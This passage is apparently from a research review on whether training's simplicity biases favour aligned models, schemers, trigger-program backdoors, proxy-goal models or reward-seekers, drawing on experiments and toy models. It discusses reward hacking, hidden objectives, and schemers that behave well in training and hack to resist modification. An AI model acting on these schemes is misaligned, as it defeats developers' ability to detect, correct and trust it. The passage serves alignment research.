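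Brown and Young also trained 96 of their 108 agents on a second object after the first. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object was enough to predict which one an agent would choose more often. Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second.

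Their explanation treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its color and shape. Training raises both until the total is high enough. In a simplified version, the total has to reach 2 and every value starts at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A red diamond is then already worth 1, so further training on red diamonds adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to diamond.

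| Order of training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In both cases the agent prefers the shape it learned first, even though the other shape earned reward more recently. The mathematics is the same as in the model with two weights that must add up to 2, where the starting point determines which perfect fit gradient descent finds, and the complexity of "cross" and "diamond" does not affect the result.

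Training order had a real but small effect. A version of the theory without it predicted the agents' choices almost as well. Brown and Young used only one random seed for each training sequence, so some differences between individual agents could be due to chance.

### How rare the revealing levels can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how common "distinguishing" levels must be in training before an agent learns the intended goal instead of the proxy goal. They call a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy goal there can earn the agent less reward than pursuing the intended goal.

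If rewards range from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore produce that agent, regardless of which goal is simpler. Whether it does depends on inductive bias, so the researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in three games.

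| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |

Longer training helped a little. In the dish game, when distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of the training levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps made little difference.

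The dish game also tests how the input affects which goal the agent adopts. Going to the cheese and going to the dish are equally complex goals, except that the network received the cheese's position in one channel and the dish's position in six. When the researchers used only one channel for the dish, ordinary training fairly reliably produced an agent that went to the cheese, even when few levels distinguished the two goals. Adding channels for the dish made training much more likely to produce an agent that went to the dish.

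Adding channels hardly changes the description length of "go to the dish", but it lowers the weight norm needed to pursue that goal. Suppose the network needs a total response of 6 to the dish. With one channel, it needs a weight of 6, whose square is 36. With six identical channels, it can use six weights of 1, whose squares add up to 6. Weight norm therefore predicts the result, as it did when Hermann and colleagues amplified one cue in a classifier's input. But gradient descent can also adjust all six weights at once, so the agent learns faster to respond to the dish, and the experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the one based on weight norm.

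### Choosing levels by regret

Developers can also change which goal an agent learns by choosing its training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a second program to look for levels where the agent has high regret, which is the best possible reward minus the reward the agent gets. If an agent always goes to the corner, its regret is high when the cheese is somewhere else, so the program gives it more of those levels. In theory, an agent that minimizes its worst-case regret can't do badly by pursuing a proxy goal on any level the program could have chosen.

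The real methods did worse than this but better than ordinary training in most cases. When 1% of levels were distinguishing, all of them trained the agent to find cheese away from the corner. The best method made altered copies of high-regret levels and was given the highest possible score on each level. It worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

When the same method had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Agents rarely scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated their regret in those levels, which were the ones that mattered.

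Choosing levels this way changes how much reward the proxy goal loses but not the complexity of either goal. If the program raised the share of distinguishing levels from 1% to 20%, going to the corner would lose 20 times as much reward on average, and the two-part code's crossover would come sooner. We therefore can't predict much from one goal being simpler than another unless we also know how often training penalizes the simpler one.

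The method needs levels where the two goals lead to different behavior, and the reward in those levels must be correct. Meeting these conditions doesn't help with a schemer that recognizes training and always behaves well there. Its regret is zero in every training level, so the program can't find a level where regret is positive.

### One aim for every environment

A language-model agent could learn separate habits for its many training tasks or a single aim, such as getting reward, that works for all of them. Redwood Research says training might favor the single aim because it gets reinforced in more situations, and because regularization (such as weight decay) and Occam's razor might favor it.

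These reasons involve different quantities. Regularization concerns weight norm, and Occam's razor usually refers to description length. Being reinforced more often isn't a kind of simplicity, since even a complicated aim could be reinforced often if it were useful everywhere.

Redwood Research adds that a schemer's extra reasoning about when to stop seeking reward might gradually disappear if it is never used during training, leaving a reward-seeker. This depends on the schemer not needing that reasoning to decide how to behave in training.

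"Getting reward" can refer to several goals. A model's goal could be the reward for a whole task, the credit that training assigns to its current action, or being deployed. If training gives a single reward at the end of each task, the first two goals lead to the same behavior in training. Both apply to every task, so their generality doesn't determine which one a model will learn.

### Toy scaling laws for reward-seeking

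In 2026, *Physics of RL* used a mathematical toy model to work out when reward-seeking should win. On each attempt at a task, the model either thinks about how to get reward or relies on a skill specific to that environment. If it thinks about reward with probability p, then

expected reward = p × (reward when it thinks about reward) + (1 − p) × (reward when it doesn't)

Suppose that a model initially thinks about reward in 1% of its attempts, and that it scores 0.8 when it does and 0.4 when it doesn't. In a single environment, the other 99% of attempts give it practice at the local skill, so its score without thinking about reward may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. Now suppose there are 100 such environments, and that the habit of thinking about reward carries over between them but local skills don't. Training in all 100 environments then strengthens the same habit, while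 each local skill improves only in its own environment. With enough environments, reward-seeking becomes common before the local skills catch up.

The number of environments needed increases as the starting probability falls. The relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log graph, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the number needed by about the same factor. Simulations with varied environments showed a similar pattern.

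This result doesn't depend on reward-seeking being simple, because the toy model has no penalty for description length, weights or computation. Reward-seeking wins because it is assumed to start with a higher score and to transfer well. One commenter wanted the model to include a penalty, since a single general skill could incur a smaller one than many local skills. The commenter also pointed out that if a reward-seeker still needs all the local skills, thinking about reward only adds to the penalty. Any complexity measure would enter the model through such a penalty.

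*Physics of RL* defines reward-seeking to include models that want reward only as a means to something else, including schemers. So even if more varied training does produce more reward-seeking, we wouldn't know whether the models are schemers or reward-seekers in the narrow sense.

### Starting odds that training magnifies

A second toy model, in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, shows that a standard reinforcement learning method can increase the odds between motives that earn exactly the same reward. Bayes' rule implies that training should leave those odds unchanged.

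The method raises each motive's score by an amount proportional to

probability of the motive × (its reward − the average reward)

and then turns the scores back into probabilities. Suppose a model acts on an aligned motive 30% of the time and a misaligned one 10% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, and the rest of its attempts earn nothing, so the average reward is 0.4. The aligned motive's score rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the misaligned one's by 0.06. After one update with a step size of 1, the odds between them have gone from 3 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. The gap keeps growing, although neither motive ever earns more than the other.

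If the misaligned motive starts out more common, the agent ends up with that one instead. The two cases can look identical throughout training, since both motives produce the same behavior. If the motives start out equally common, the outcome depends on chance, because the method learns from a limited sample of attempts and whichever motive turns up more often at first gains an advantage. The maze agents that settled on different color channels are a similar case.

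Geodesic presents this as an aid to intuition rather than proof that language models behave the same way. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* provides some evidence that they do, using language models with built-in ways of behaving. One model had two such behaviors, called Alice and Bob. When the researchers rewarded correct answers in the first of two settings, Alice took over. When they rewarded correct answers in the second, Bob took over, and accuracy in the first setting fell to 0% even though the questions were identical in both. Changing the rewarded setting changed which behavior took over, so a fixed ranking of the two by simplicity can't explain both results.

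### Reward hacking that spreads

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but could get full marks on all of them by hacking. If hacking is rare at the start, the model first learns to work honestly. With enough further training, it switches to hacking because hacking earns more reward. In this case, reward determines the final behavior, and how rare hacking is at the start affects how long the model takes to get there.

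Some evidence suggests that models carry such behavior beyond the cases they trained on. The model that Anthropic researchers trained in 2025 to have a hidden objective exploited reward-model flaws that had been left out of its further training. *Physics of RL* reports that its author and colleagues have seen reasoning about reward emerge naturally in practice.

These observations are compatible with several motives. Redwood Research doesn't count a habit such as hardcoding the answers to faulty tests as reward-seeking, and a habit can spread to similar tasks without a general aim. Developers could keep a high-quality grader out of training and use it later to check for hacking. But a schemer might also hack, to keep training from changing it, and it would fail the same check.

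They are also compatible with several measures of simplicity. Emergent misalignment is a better-studied case of narrow training that changes behavior broadly. Soligo and colleagues trained a narrow solution to compare with the general one. Soligo (2025) also reports that, for the same weight norm, the general solution has a larger effect on the model's predictions of ordinary training text. This suggests that the general solution uses something the model already relied on, so earlier training may explain its adoption as much as simplicity does. A similar test of reward hacking would compare a model that hacks only on its training tasks with one that hacks everywhere.

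Adding more environments alone wouldn't show why a general aim wins, because description length, weight norm and the toy model could all predict more reward-seeking. Description length predicts it because one aim replaces many habits, weight norm could predict it for a similar reason, and the toy model predicts it because of transfer. *Physics of RL* proposes first training a language model to think about reward more often, then checking whether it needs fewer environments before reward-seeking takes over. If it did, that would be evidence that starting odds matter. But the extra training might also give the model a shorter pointer to the idea of reward, so experimenters would need to measure goal complexity before and after that training.

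## Comparing the verdicts of the different measures

Nobody knows which complexity measure best describes gradient descent, so a conclusion about goals is safest if it doesn't depend on which measure we use. One model is robustly simpler than another if some plausible measures rank it as simpler and none rank it as more complex.

Without the word "plausible", no model could pass this test, because someone can always design a language in which a chosen program is short. But it is hard to say what makes a measure plausible. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives an example using the numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. Suppose we know that a function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess f(x) = x, but

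f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits equally well, and it turns 0 into 9. We might call this function complex because it comes from the large family of cubic formulas. However, it also belongs to a family of only 361 formulas, and the family of straight lines has 361 members too. The small cubic family looks contrived, but mainly because we already prefer straight lines.

This comparison includes only measures that researchers proposed for reasons unrelated to aligned models and schemers, so it excludes language 2, whose designer gave the intended goal a one-bit name.

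### Seven measures and three comparisons

The table lists the simpler model in each pair, assuming that both models do equally well in training and that the schemer and the trigger program rarely misbehave. Entries marked "guess" depend on untested assumptions.

| Measure | Aligned model or schemer | Aligned model or trigger program | Aligned model or proxy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Schemer, if the intended goal takes many bits to specify (guess) | Aligned | Proxy, if its cue is shorter to describe |
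| Average speed | Aligned, slightly (guess) | Aligned, very slightly | About equal (guess) |
| Levin complexity | Schemer, if its program is shorter (guess) | Aligned | Proxy, if its cue is shorter to describe |
| Average sensitivity | Almost tied | Almost tied | Depends on the cue |
| Worst-case sensitivity | Aligned or tied (guess) | Aligned or tied | Depends on the cue (guess) |
| Weight norm | Unclear | Aligned (guess) | Depends on how easily the network can extract each cue |
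| Complexity of training outputs | Tied | Tied | Tied |

The aligned program beats or roughly ties with the trigger program in every row, because the trigger program adds parts to the aligned program and removes none. The one small qualification is that adding an exception can lower average sensitivity very slightly if ordinary behavior already depends on the bits in the signal.

The table also leaves out measures that depend on where training starts, such as the size of the change from the starting model. If that model already misbehaves, the smallest change that corrects its behavior in training may leave an exception in which it still misbehaves. The trigger program would then be simpler by this measure.

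The schemer's rank depends on the measure. Description length and Levin complexity can favor it because its goal is shorter, while speed counts against it because it does extra computation. If a pointer to the intended goal is as short as the schemer's goal, description length no longer favors the schemer, and the aligned model wins or ties on every measure that gives a clear result.

The proxy model's rank depends on the cue it follows. No row clearly favors the aligned model in the coin game, so the proxy model is probably robustly simpler there. An arrow pointing to the coin would remove most of that advantage. If the coin sometimes moves, the two models no longer score equally. In that case, the result under the two-part code in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* also depends on the amount of data.

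### Why the weight-norm entry is unclear

Two theorems suggest different answers for the schemer's weight norm. Musat proved that the smallest norm of a looped network follows description length, which can favor the schemer. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studied residual networks, whose layers don't repeat and each add their result to their input. In these networks, a norm that counts each weight by its effect on the output roughly follows circuit size.

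Circuit size includes the operations a schemer uses to reason about training as well as the information it stores. Jacot expects the smallest circuit to be a poor substitute for the shortest program when the program's running time is much greater than its length. Working out good behavior from a short goal on every run adds running time while keeping the schemer's program short, so circuit size could favor the aligned model even if description length favors the schemer.

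The theorem about residual networks is too coarse to settle the question, because translating a circuit into a residual network and back can square its size in the worst case, turning a million operations into as many as a trillion. Also, neither theorem covers ordinary transformers. A reasoning model resembles a looped network when it writes a long chain of thought and a fixed circuit when it answers in one pass, so the better comparison might depend on how much it writes before answering.

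### From single models to whole classes

The table compares individual models, but there are many possible schemers and trigger programs. Training could be likely to produce one of them even if each is unlikely. Carlsmith gives the example of a box of gas, where the molecules are likely to be roughly evenly spread even though each particular arrangement of them is unlikely.

Under the halving rule, the weight of a class is the sum of its members' weights. Suppose the aligned program is a bits long, and each trigger program consists of the aligned program followed by a description of an exception. Suppose also that the descriptions use a prefix-free code, in which no complete description is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where one ends. If the descriptions have lengths e₁, e₂ and so on, the Kraft inequality requires that

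2^(−e₁) + 2^(−e₂) + … ≤ 1

The total weight of the trigger programs is therefore

2^(−a) × (2^(−e₁) + 2^(−e₂) + …) ≤ 2^(−a)

The right-hand side is the weight of the aligned program, so all the trigger programs together are at most as likely as the aligned program, however many exceptions there are.

This assumes that having no exception is the default. A real code needs a way to encode "no exception". If that takes one bit, the aligned model and the models with exceptions each lose half their weight, and the limit still holds. If it takes three bits, the aligned model gets an eighth of the weight, and the models with exceptions could share the other seven eighths.

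Odds of one to one would mean that half of all training runs produced a trigger program. But these programs would cover every possible exception, many of them harmless, such as using a different greeting on Tuesdays. If a particular kind of misbehavior takes 20 bits to describe, all the trigger programs that lead to it have a combined weight of at most about a millionth of the aligned model's.

Schemers don't contain the aligned model's goal, so the length of that goal doesn't count against them, and enough schemers can together be more likely than a simpler aligned model. For example, if the aligned goal takes 14 bits, 1,024 schemers with 20-bit goals are together 16 times as likely as the aligned model. If scheming also takes ten extra bits of code, they are together only 1/64 as likely as the aligned model.

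The Kraft inequality limits the total weight of all scheming goals to 1, so together they can outweigh an aligned goal of g bits by at most 2^g to 1. For a 14-bit goal, the limit is 16,384 to 1. For a goal at Carlsmith's 50-bit maximum, it is about 10^15 to 1, which is no higher than the limit for a single schemer. If the aligned goal takes 5,000 bits, the limit is too high to be useful. There may also be many aligned goals, since developers might be satisfied with any of several slightly different ones.

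Measures that don't use the halving rule penalize trigger programs less. Average sensitivity doesn't correct for the number of possible exceptions, and speed has a similar problem because each check for a trigger adds little running time.

Weight norm doesn't necessarily solve this problem either. Suppose each extra unit of weight norm makes a function 1,000 times less likely. A network with k nonzero weights can store about k log₂ k bits, so once k is well over 1,000, each further nonzero weight multiplies the number of possible functions by more than 1,000. The functions' combined probability would then grow without limit. Musat points out that this happens with any fixed factor, so no such penalty can give a valid probability distribution.

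To match the halving rule, the penalty on weights would have to grow with the difficulty of the task. Musat proved that the best solution under weight decay compresses the data almost optimally if the penalty rises with the logarithm of the total description length. For a rule and data that together take a million bits, the penalty would be about 20 bits per unit of weight. But this result covers only the single best solution, not the combined weight of a class.

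### Simplicity realism

Agreement between the rows would be stronger evidence if the measures were independent. On the view Carlsmith calls "simplicity realism", simplicity is one objective quantity that the various measures all track imperfectly. If this view is right, either the aligned model or the schemer is simpler (unless they tie), and any row with a different verdict is an inaccurate measurement.

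Researchers have tested how well the measures agree by computing several of them on the same functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes drawing a small network's weights at random 100 million times to sample functions of seven-bit inputs. The functions' scores on five complexity measures mostly rose and fell together. These measures included compressed length, the size of a minimized logical expression, and the share of inputs at which flipping a single bit changes the output.

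The main disagreement involved entropy, which depends only on how evenly a function's outputs divide between yes and no. When the inputs are in numerical order, a function that depends only on the last bit can produce the string 10101010…, which has the highest possible entropy but compresses very well. Bhattamishra and colleagues found the same kind of exception when they compared measures on random transformers and LSTMs. A function that copies one input bit has maximum entropy but low sensitivity.

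The measures agree partly because a function that almost always gives the same answer is simple by most of them. According to a bound in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), a function of n bits that gives its rarer answer on T inputs needs fewer than 2nT operations. For seven bits, that limit is 14 operations if one input gets the rarer answer and 896 if half of them do. But this can't fully explain the agreement, because in the 2018 experiments networks still made more errors on functions with longer compressed descriptions when entropy was fixed at its maximum.

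A theorem also explains part of the agreement. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) connects the similar results for different measures to Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which shows that a function's degree is at most the square of its worst-case sensitivity. No such bound holds for average sensitivity. The 20-bit exception has a degree of 20 but an average sensitivity of almost zero, so the theorem doesn't remove the disagreement that matters most for trigger programs.

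Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, extended these comparisons to functions with continuous inputs. They gave networks random weights, ran them on a grid of inputs, and measured the frequency, polynomial order and compressed length of the outputs. The three measures were closely correlated, but networks with different activation functions (the nonlinear operation in each unit) produced patterns that differed visibly in ways none of the measures captured.

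Teney and colleagues also found that the bias towards simple functions depends on a network's design. ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalization push networks towards simple functions, while other activation functions and operations that multiply internal values can push them towards complex ones. One specially built network had no bias towards low frequencies. So even if simplicity is objective, some networks may not be biased towards simple functions.

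Training settings matter too. In one set of experiments from *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, image classifiers that fitted nearly all their training examples got 85% of new ones right if their starting weights were small, but only 59% if they were large. With a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights, the difference shrank to 0.3 percentage points.

### Functions that split the measures

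Parity shows that the measures don't all track one quantity, since it has a short description but the highest possible sensitivity. Its parameter volume depends on the type of network. Bhattamishra and colleagues got the parity of five bits about once in 30,000 random draws of a small LSTM's parameters, whereas a function picked at random would be parity less than once in two billion tries. They never got it in 10 million draws of a transformer's parameters.

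The measures disagree about other functions in similar ways. Jacot describes ease of computation and smoothness as essentially "orthogonal" when there are many inputs. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold is easy to compute but not smooth, while a typical smooth function of many inputs can require an enormous circuit. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) proposes polynomial degree as a practical measure because researchers can estimate it for trained networks and train networks to reduce it. But rounding a number down to the nearest ten takes only a short program, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* uses it as an example of a function that low-degree polynomials fit very badly.

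A realist could reply that such functions are unusual and that the measures agree on what real networks learn. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. In Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they compared estimates of the local learning coefficient with how much they could compress the weights before the error rose by a set amount. Models with higher coefficients were generally harder to compress. When compression meant storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. However, both measures depend on how much change to its weights a model can tolerate, so we would expect some agreement.

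Sensitivity has worked less well in large models. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* that common sensitivity measures can't distinguish a complex model from a simple one with large outputs. For example, between x = 0 and x = 1, the line y = 10x rises by 10, while the ripple y = 0.01 sin(100x) moves up and down by a total of about 0.64. A measure based on total change would rank the straight line as more complex.

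They tested this on CLIP models, which match images with text, by making the activation functions smoother in small steps. An existing sensitivity measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 for one network, while their own measure, which divides sensitivity to coarse features by sensitivity to fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. The test assumes that the smoother networks were simpler. The problem with large outputs doesn't affect average sensitivity for yes-or-no functions, where every change is the same size, but it would if the idea were applied to a real model's numerical scores.

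Most of these studies are of little use for assessing schemers, because frequency, entropy, sensitivity and compressed length depend only on the function a network computes. Agreement among these measures can't show whether a schemer's shorter goal matters more than its extra computation. The correlations are also far too coarse to reveal a difference of 50 bits between two goals.
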